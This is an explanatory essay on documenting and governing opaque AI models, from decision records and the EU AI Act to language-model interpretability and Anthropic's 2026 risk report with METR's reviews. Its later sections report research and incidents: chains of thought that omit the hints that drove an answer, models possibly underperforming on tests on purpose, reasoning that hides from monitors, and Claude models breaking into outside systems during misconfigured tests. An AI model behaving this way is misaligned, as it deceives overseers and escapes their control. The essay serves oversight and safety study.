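An organisation that chooses an opaque model may have to defend the choice years later, after the people who made it have left. It needs four kinds of record, and different people usually keep them:

- The decision record gives the reasons for choosing the opaque model, the evidence, the limits on its use and the person who approved it.
- The technical file describes how the developers built and tested the model.
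- Logs capture what happened in each case.
- The change record lists what has altered since launch, such as new versions, settings and uses.

Suppose a patient deteriorates without setting off a sepsis alarm, and the family asks why. The technical file gives the model's error rate. The log shows the patient's score, and the change record shows that the hospital raised the alarm threshold a week earlier. Only the decision record shows why the hospital accepted a model whose failure to raise an alarm nobody could explain, and how the hospital had planned to deal with missed cases.

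### The fields of the decision record

Two or three pages with links to the evidence are usually enough if each of the ten fields is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.

The record's statement of purpose should include both what the model predicts and which decision the prediction informs. For the pneumonia models, writing these down together would have given someone a chance to notice the mismatch between them.

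Under alternatives, the organisation lists every readable model it tried, with the results and roughly how much work went into each. "Logistic regression performed worse" is not enough, because a better model that is still readable might have closed most of the gap.

The next field states, for each audience, what nobody can explain to them. Specialists, patients and auditors lack different explanations, and "the model is a black box" doesn't identify any of them.

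The record should state the evidence of benefit in terms of outcomes that matter to the people concerned, with a range and the kind of test that produced it. The field on possible harm should name the groups at risk, including any that were too small in the test data to measure. Each safeguard should appear beside the gap it is meant to cover, and if a gap has no safeguard, that space should be left visibly empty.

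Dissent is the field most likely to be missing from the record. Objectors should be able to enter their objection in their own words without the approver's permission, and the approver should have to reply in writing. Sandra Palmen's memo to the Dutch tax authority shows that a written warning can lead to no action. If a reply had been compulsory, her superiors could still have refused to act, but one of them would have had to sign the refusal.

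The last three fields contain the name of an independent approver, a review date on which permission to use the system lapses unless someone renews it, and a numerical condition for withdrawing the system, with the name of the person who can withdraw it.

For the invented screening programme, in which the opaque model is worth using only if staff would find a hidden fault soon enough, the record might look like this:

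| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict which of 100,000 people screened each year have the disease, to decide who gets follow-up tests. Not for people who already have symptoms. |
| Alternatives tried | Three readable models. The best found 800 of 1,000 cases and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. The opaque model found 840 and flagged 6%. |
| What nobody can explain | To specialists: which features lowered a score. To patients: why the model cleared their scan. To auditors: whether the model depends on the type of scanner. |
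| Evidence of benefit | 40 more cases found a year (95% range 15 to 65), tested at clinics outside the training data. 990 more healthy people sent for tests. No trial yet of patients' health. |
| Who could be harmed | People at clinics with new scanners, a quarter of the total. People under 40, of whom the test included only 60. |
| Safeguards | Scanner dependence: specialists re-read 500 cleared scans a month from clinics with new scanners. Under-40s: a specialist reads every scan. Unexplained clearances: patients can ask for a specialist's reading. |
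| Dissent | The head of radiology wanted to wait until every clinic had its new scanner. The approver replied that a year's delay could mean 40 missed cases. |
| Approver | The medical director |
| Review date | Six months after launch, and before any new version |
| Withdrawal | Six or more missed cases among the 1,500 scans re-read in a quarter. The readable model takes over the same day. |

A reader can argue with this, for instance by pointing out that the approver's reply assumes the model has no fault, which is what the head of radiology doubted.

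### Logs and changes

Inputs and outputs are not enough to reconstruct a decision. Jankov and Piernot point out that business software often logs these for an AI service but omits the model version, configuration, thresholds and any later processing. If a lender refuses an applicant with a score of 640, someone checking the refusal needs to know the threshold that applied that day to tell whether it was correct under the lender's own rules. Where a person reviewed the case, the log should also include the reviewer's first judgement and final decision.

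Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. Logs from a credit or recruitment model must help to identify risks and support monitoring, but a provider could plausibly argue that they comply without recording the threshold.

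Deployers must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. The six-month minimum would be too short for the screening programme, where a missed case may not cause symptoms for two years. Data protection law can limit how long an organisation may keep personal data, so the programme should settle the period before launch and write down its reasons. The programme can test its logs by taking 20 closed cases and trying to reproduce each output with the archived version of the model. If the scores differ, something is missing from the log.

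The change record matters because, as Jankov and Piernot put it, a system tested in spring may not behave the same way in autumn. Vendors update or replace the models they host, the cases the system handles change, and deployers make changes of their own. Raising the threshold for a sepsis alarm, for example, can silence many alarms without altering the model. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022) recommends tracking every version closely enough to tell an affected person why an earlier or later version might have reached a different result. Each entry should also show which tests staff repeated and whether the original decision to use the model still stands.

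### What the rules ask for

No single set of rules asks for all four records in full.

| | EU AI Act | Canada (E-23) | United States (SR 26-2) | ICO and Turing guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the organisation chose the model | Reasons for key design choices | Rationale, selection criteria and approval | Key modelling choices | Why a more interpretable technique would not do, and the risks of a black box |
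| How developers built and tested it | Data, design, accuracy by group, signed test reports | Data, assumptions, expert judgement, tests | Design, construction and tests | Data, performance measures, error rates by group |
| What happened in each case | Automatic logs | Not specified | Not specified | How staff explained the decision |
| What changed | Changes over the system's life | Version, reviews and monitoring status | Recommendations, responses and exceptions | Every update and how versions differ |

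*Article 11* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up the technical file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include what the system is designed to optimise, the trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements, where the data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must explain its main design choices, but it could do that without having built a readable model for comparison.

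Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what will happen if the risks materialise. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment covers roughly half of the decision record, but leaves out the alternatives and the evidence of benefit.

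These duties, like the Act's oversight rules, start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The screening model is a medical device, so it would probably fall into the later group. Its maker could then use a single set of documents to meet both the Act and the device rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* text. But Article 27 applies only to Annex III systems, so a hospital screening 100,000 people might not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, even though a small lender scoring a few hundred applicants would have to.

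Canada's E-23 has the most practical checklist. OSFI asks for six items for every model, such as its owner, its risk rating and whether it came from a vendor. Models with more than negligible risk need 11 more, including the approved uses, the limitations, the approver and the date of the next review. A bank could fill in all 17 without naming any alternative it rejected, although its separate model development standards should include criteria for choosing between models.

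The Federal Reserve's non-binding guidance has only two sentences under the heading of documentation, on how adequate records help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair faulty models. Elsewhere, it treats documenting a model's design as part of validation.

The ICO and Turing guidance comes closest to the decision record, because it advises organisations to state whether the use allowed "maximally interpretable" techniques and, if not, why not. It also advises them to give evidence that they have met the ICO's conditions for using a black box. But the guidance is not a statutory code, so an organisation can ignore this advice unless a binding duty requires the same thing. None of the four has a field for dissent.

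### Assurance cases

A folder of documents can be complete without supporting the conclusion that the model is fit to use. An assurance case is a structured argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used such arguments for the safety of railways, offshore platforms and military equipment, and the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest them as a way to organise AI documentation. A general claim, such as "the screening model is safe to use", rests on several narrower ones. This is one of them:

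| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff will discover a fault linked to the new scanners within three months. |
| Context | A quarter of the people screened attend clinics with new scanners. The fault would cost 200 detections a year. |
| Argument | Specialists re-read 500 cleared scans a month, so the missed cases will show up. |
| Assumption | The specialists recognise every case that the model missed. |
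| Evidence | The sampling rules, the specialists' rota and a calculation of how many missed cases to expect |

The calculation is needed to check the claim, because the chance of catching the fault depends on which clinics the scans come from. If the specialists draw their 1,500 scans each quarter from all the clinics, they should find two or three missed cases when the model is sound and about six when it has the fault. A rule that withdraws the model at six would therefore catch the fault in only about half of all quarters. If they draw all 1,500 from the clinics with new scanners, they should find about 15 missed cases when the fault is present, and the rule would have a more than 99% chance of catching it that quarter. The same rule would withdraw a sound model about once in five years.

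A programme that had written only "specialists re-read a random sample" would have looked equally careful. The narrow sample can't reveal a fault at the other clinics, so the programme would need a second sample, with its own claim, to cover them. The assumption about how many missed cases the specialists recognise is also generous. If they recognise only half, they would find seven or eight on average when the fault is present, and the rule of six would fail to detect it about a quarter of the time.

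The strength of an assurance case depends on its evidence. In an example from the ICO and Turing guidance, the claim is that a system is robust enough, the argument is that its training included deliberately difficult cases, and the evidence is proof that the developers included them. Results from testing the system on difficult cases would be better evidence, because proof that the training took place does not show that it worked.

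The approach can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe. A reviewer whose job is to find weaknesses in the case, and who gains nothing if the model is deployed, offers some protection against this assumption.

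### When the vendor holds the evidence

A deployer that buys its model may have to account for a decision without having all the information it needs. Jankov and Piernot describe an AI-assisted decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, often controlled by several organisations. For example, a lender may know its own threshold, while the scoring company knows which version of the model ran that day and a cloud provider holds the logs.

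The AI Act only partly solves this. Providers write the technical file for authorities and the bodies that certify products, while an ordinary deployer receives the instructions for use. Deployers keep the logs under their control. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, providers also keep the logs under theirs.

The 2026 amendment goes further for companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one, for example by using a tool for sorting customer emails to rank job applicants. Such a company legally becomes the provider. Under the text published on EUR-Lex, the original provider must then supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. However, it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a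 high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the new provider with all the legal duties of a provider but without the evidence it needs from the original provider.

American banking regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for a bank to develop an understanding of the model's design and data and to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The ICO and the Turing Institute suggest that buyers ask for an assurance case before they sign. A buyer has the most bargaining power at that point, so the contract should secure at least these things:

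- test results for each group of people the buyer serves, including the poor ones
- notice of a new version, with time to test it before it goes live
- an archived copy of each version, or a promise to rerun old cases on it
- complete logs in a readable format, including after the contract ends
- access for the buyer's auditor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary

A large supplier may refuse to provide any of this to a small hospital. The hospital can still run the model silently on its own patients and record the results. It should list what the supplier withholds in the field for what nobody can explain, where the approver will see it. If only the missing evidence could justify the purchase, the hospital should not buy the model.

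### Opacity that suits the decision-maker

A vendor that refuses to disclose its methods may be protecting an invention or hiding a weakness, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) analyzes this using a concept from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but knows more and wants something different. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are the agencies and companies that decide about people's jobs, homes and credit. Private firms count as agents because laws, including those against discrimination, give them duties to the public.

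The interests can first diverge when the agent designs the system. Suppose a lender earns £500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. It expects to make money only on applicants who are at least 91% likely to repay. If a refusal costs a creditworthy applicant £1,000, say because the next lender charges more, counting that loss as well would lower the threshold to 77%. The lender refuses applicants between 77% and 91% because its calculation leaves out their losses. The law may well allow this choice, but an applicant who receives only a score can't see that the lender made it. Cofone and Strandburg describe a similar bias in public bodies, which may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining many who would not have reoffended.

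The interests diverge again when someone asks for disclosure, which exposes the agent to lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while most of the benefits go to others. Agents usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system, or that applicants would game it by changing what the model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both claims can be true, but they don't think the agent should decide whether they are. They add that the agent chose the algorithm, and therefore how technically opaque the system would be.

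Their proposal starts with the pattern of errors. A company can reveal how often its decisions are wrong, in which direction and for which groups, without giving away its method or helping anyone to cheat. If error rates differed widely between groups, or if errors fell mostly in one direction, the company would be presumed to owe further disclosure unless it could show otherwise. That disclosure need not be public. A regulator could see the design, and applicants could see what they need to correct a mistake, while competitors would see nothing.

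This is a promising way to decide whose secrets to examine more closely, but it depends on knowing the model's errors, and lenders cannot count the creditworthy applicants they refused. Cofone and Strandburg also rely on the view that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. With images or free text, an organisation may have chosen an opaque model because nothing else worked. The alternatives field helps to separate these cases from those where an explainable model would have done almost as well. A company that tested good readable models and lost 40 detections by using them had a reason for opacity, but one that never tested any has not yet given a reason.

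### How complete real records are

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known test of a duty to publish. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

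These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool does. A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, has concluded that the law doesn't apply, or has ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, so an organisation should also record any decision that a rule does not apply, and the reasons for it.

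Enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Even a published audit can mislead. Audit summaries give an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 10 of another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the true ratio is 0.55. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines cases in which a published rate supported one conclusion but another figure the auditor had already calculated supported the opposite. It proposes nine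 items that every audit report should include and argues that they take little work to add. Regulators and buyers generally see the report and not the code, so they cannot recover a figure the auditor leaves out.

Public registers have the same weakness on a larger scale. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for publishing how and why they use algorithmic tools, as the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* explains. Central government departments must use it, with exemptions for information whose release could harm commercial interests or help people game a process, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Cofone and Strandburg want outsiders to check these same two reasons for withholding information. By April 2026 the register held 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic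 Transparency Recording Standard*, and departments had published one for every relevant tool they had identified as of March 2025.

Nobody outside the departments checks whether they identified all their tools or described them correctly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the British records as self-declared and unverified, and finds that failing to register a tool has no formal consequences. The AI Act will be stricter about missing entries. Under Article 26, as published by the European Commission, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use it. Registration still doesn't guarantee a useful entry. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman, which found that no country had comprehensive disclosure standards for public-sector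 AI that a court could enforce.

Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of their statements were hard to find or contained little information.

All of this evidence concerns documents for the public, which organisations have some reason to keep vague. Their internal records may be better, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* suggests otherwise for medium-sized companies, based on a practitioner's impression rather than a survey. Many of these companies reportedly point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. They also have policies on how long to keep records, but often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

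### What an auditor or a court can use

Critics of these duties fear that they create paperwork without making anyone safer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment, presented as a simplification, mostly gave the EU more time. The amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical file and lets deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, but neither change removes much of the content.

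The objection has force, because describing a model takes specialists' time away from testing it. Matching the documentation to what the model decides would answer the objection more fully than shortening the forms. A model that chooses which customers receive a brochure needs little more than OSFI's six items. For a model that decides who gets treatment, most of the decision record consists of results the organisation should have obtained anyway, and if writing them down takes months, it probably had not obtained them.

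Such records can serve as evidence in court. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK's specific safeguards for automated decisions do not cover those with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. Huq turns to an older rule, the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, which requires a public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for the decision. A court could ask an official who followed a risk score what she knew about its reliability. A record of the model's error rates and limits, which she had read before deciding, would be a better answer than a general policy on responsible AI, which would not be enough.

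The date of a record matters as much as its contents. Reasons that an organisation writes down after a complaint may be honest, but nobody can be sure they were its reasons when it made the decision. Each entry should have a date and a named author, and corrections should leave the old text legible. The record should also include failed tests and rejected models, because an auditor who sees only successes cannot know how many attempts came before them.

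However, a frank record can be used against the organisation in court. If a hospital writes that "the model may miss cases at clinics with new scanners", a patient whose case is missed at one of those clinics can cite that sentence in a lawsuit, so the hospital's lawyers may advise vaguer wording. Courts and regulators can reduce this pressure by treating a known risk with a sensible safeguard more leniently than a risk that nobody looked for. The organisation can also keep a full version for auditors and a shorter one for the public, as long as the two are consistent.

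Before launch, the organisation can test the record on a competent person who had no part in the decision. She gets an afternoon to find the evidence for the claimed benefit, reconstruct one test case from the logs, and work out what would lead the organisation to withdraw the model and who would order it. If she cannot find something, an auditor probably will not find it either.

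## General-purpose models, whose reasoning nobody can fully explain

A sepsis alarm does one task, so a hospital can test it on that task and compare it with a points score. Developers train large language models to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing and then to follow instructions. These models are harder to judge this way because the same model can summarise a case file, draft a refusal letter or write software. Rystrøm and colleagues treat these general-purpose systems as a separate class from black-box models that score or classify, and they warn that conclusions about one class may not hold for the other.

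### Why the usual conditions are hard to apply

Suppose a council buys a language model to summarise family case files for its social workers. Staff soon use it to draft letters, translate documents and suggest which families to visit first. The council can infer little about these other uses from good evidence about the summaries. By the rule of three, it would need to check 300 summaries without finding a serious error to rule out a serious-error rate of 1%, and then do the same for 300 letters. With twelve uses, it would have to check 3,600 outputs, and start again whenever the supplier replaced the model. It would also have to define a serious error, because two good summaries of the same file can differ, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence but leave out a neighbour's report of bruises.

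The comparison with a readable model is difficult too, because no points score can write a summary. The council can instead compare the model with a social worker who writes summaries by hand. If the output is used to make a decision, an organisation can also split the task. A lender could have the language model copy eight facts, such as income and rent, from an applicant's documents, and then use a points score to decide. Staff can check each fact against the documents. But if the model copies each fact correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight are correct for only 92% of applicants.

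Deployers also know little about how developers trained these models. If the council tests a model on published cases, the model may have been trained on them, which would make the results look too good. American bank regulators offer little help with such problems. The Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance on model risk, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving," and tells banks to use their existing risk management practices to determine suitable controls.

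The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They use the form to record a model's architecture and size, its intended uses, the main training choices and the reasons for them, the sources of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Some entries are for companies that build the model into their own systems. Others, including those on computing power and energy, are only for authorities that request them. A council that buys a finished product is a deployer and is not entitled to either set. The form would help a company building such a product understand the model's intended uses, but no entry explains why the model produces a particular output.

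### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the explanation that other opaque models lack. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether the chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

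Suppose that something improper influences one answer in ten, and that the written reasoning mentions the influence in a quarter of those cases and never mentions one falsely. If a reviewer reads the reasoning and finds nothing suspicious, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the answer was improperly influenced only from 10% to 7.7%. If the reasoning does mention an improper influence, she can conclude that there was one.

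Those models are now well out of date, but the test had a weakness that also applies to newer ones. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, March 2026), which the interpretability company Goodfire lists among its research, supports this. On easy questions, the researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the text revealed it, so much of the later text was for show. On harder questions, the text followed the model's progress more closely.

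Anthropic relied on this in 2026 when it assessed the risks of its newest models. The evidence, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, was that the models did badly in tests that required them to reason without writing it down or to keep things out of their written reasoning. But a model that recognised the tests could have done badly on purpose. Mowshowitz also notes Anthropic's disclosure that its training had exposed the written reasoning to grading. Such grading can teach a model to leave out whatever would lose marks without changing its behaviour.

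A lender should therefore not copy a language model's stated reasons into a refusal letter, because the letter has to give the real reasons. The chain of thought is more useful to someone looking for misconduct, who can investigate whatever it reveals.

### What researchers can see inside

Researchers can also look at the calculation itself. In circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, they go through three steps:

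1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the first, using features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, they trace which features influenced one another and the answer.
3. They change some of those features in the original model and check that its answer changes as the tracing predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found that the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its actual calculation. It had estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when asked how it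 had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

The method's inventors got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The method is also open to Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because the second network only imitates the original and sometimes differs from it.

Researchers relied on such imitations because they thought the original network was unreadable. Its basic units, called neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from China, have one main job and another 7% have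 two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", and Cammarata treats this as a single idea that grew. The percentage also depends on how much weak activity the researcher ignores, as Cammarata acknowledges.

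*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), offers a stricter test. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

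*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, points to the same conclusion. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two subjects that look unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

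If these findings hold up, researchers may no longer need an imitation, but they would still have far too much to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model, from Google, needs about 286,000 for every token (a word or part of one), compared with 14,000 for the smallest. A letter of 500 tokens would therefore involve about 143 million neuron activations. At one second each, reading them would take about four and a half years, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents do the reading, which makes it feasible but means that someone has to check the agents.

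Partial readings can still reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods lowered the models' scores on tests of that knowledge but appeared to hide it rather than remove it. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

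Auditors can find faults in a model by reading its written reasoning or analyzing its internals, but neither method can yet establish that a model has no dangerous tendency. If auditors find no fault, the model may be safe, or it may have a fault in a part nobody has examined.

### Releasing a model because of what it cannot do

Developers have released these models anyway, and some publish their reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covers its models as of 15 July, including one for internal use only. The longest argument concerns misalignment, roughly the possibility that a model acts in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In outline, Anthropic adds up the expected catastrophic harm from three kinds of misalignment:

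risk = Σ (P × H × U)

where P is the chance that the kind exists, H is the harm it would do, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The three kinds are misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so Anthropic argues qualitatively that each product is small. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could act on a hidden aim without leaving signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. To use invented numbers, if P is 2% and U is 10%, the expected harm is 0.2% of the possible harm H. A model that can hide its aims is harder to catch both in testing and in use. If that raises P to 10%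 and U to 50%, the expected harm is 5% of H, or 25 times as much.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Mowshowitz accepts the rating but doubts some of the support for it, particularly the assumption that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. Anthropic's own record supports this doubt. During cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, along with a fourth incident from January, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A wider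 search of some 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were only a secondary reason. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

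The other two reviews concern the risk that AI could automate research and development.

| Review | What METR had | Conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The February report and some non-public material | Risk very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low | This was mainly because capabilities were limited |
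| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR eventually agreed because later evidence suggested that the model could not do the work. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged the risk low but was less sure that the models were below Anthropic's warning line.

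The argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm holds only until the model improves enough to do such harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes this argument from two others, that controls would contain a capable model and that a capable model can be trusted. Once the first argument fails, the developer has to rely on one of the other two. The control argument needs good monitoring, and METR found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than it appeared. The trust argument needs a way to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when tested, and better explanations would have to provide that.

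The change could also be hard to anticipate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. A developer relying on inability should therefore choose a test that isn't saturated and state in advance which result would invalidate its argument, just as a hospital should state how many missed cases would lead it to withdraw its screening model.

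### Outside assessors with inside access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An Update on Independent Evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than those of the October misalignment review, which Anthropic could have blocked, though it made no redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our First Phase of Embedded Assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

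Outside assessors may see evidence that the public does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In an earlier pilot, covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies withheld almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report pointed out. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, since faster competitors could add to the risk, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Because METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred, readers can at least judge how much they are relying on its word.

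Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks transparency about evidence matters more than formal verification for now. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, so assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do. Competitors could then copy what works, and outside researchers could judge how well the assessors did their job.

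Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the arrangement more completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This criticism of the comparison is fair, because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law. But METR's work can still be useful. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to hand over transcripts, before METR had drawn any conclusion from them.

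These assessments cover catastrophic risks, so a council still has to test its own use of a model. A model found unlikely to sabotage AI research could leave reports of bruises out of its summaries.

### Deploying now or waiting

Amodei makes the best-known case for continuing to develop these models. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build the technology responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also sees a risk in the lack of explanation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he called for methods that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and in September 2026 he called for slower development.

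In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, cannot read a system's aims from the billions of numbers that make it up, and may be unable to fix their mistakes once a system is powerful enough to resist correction. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made milder requests, including a pause of at least six months and research focused on making existing systems safer and more interpretable.

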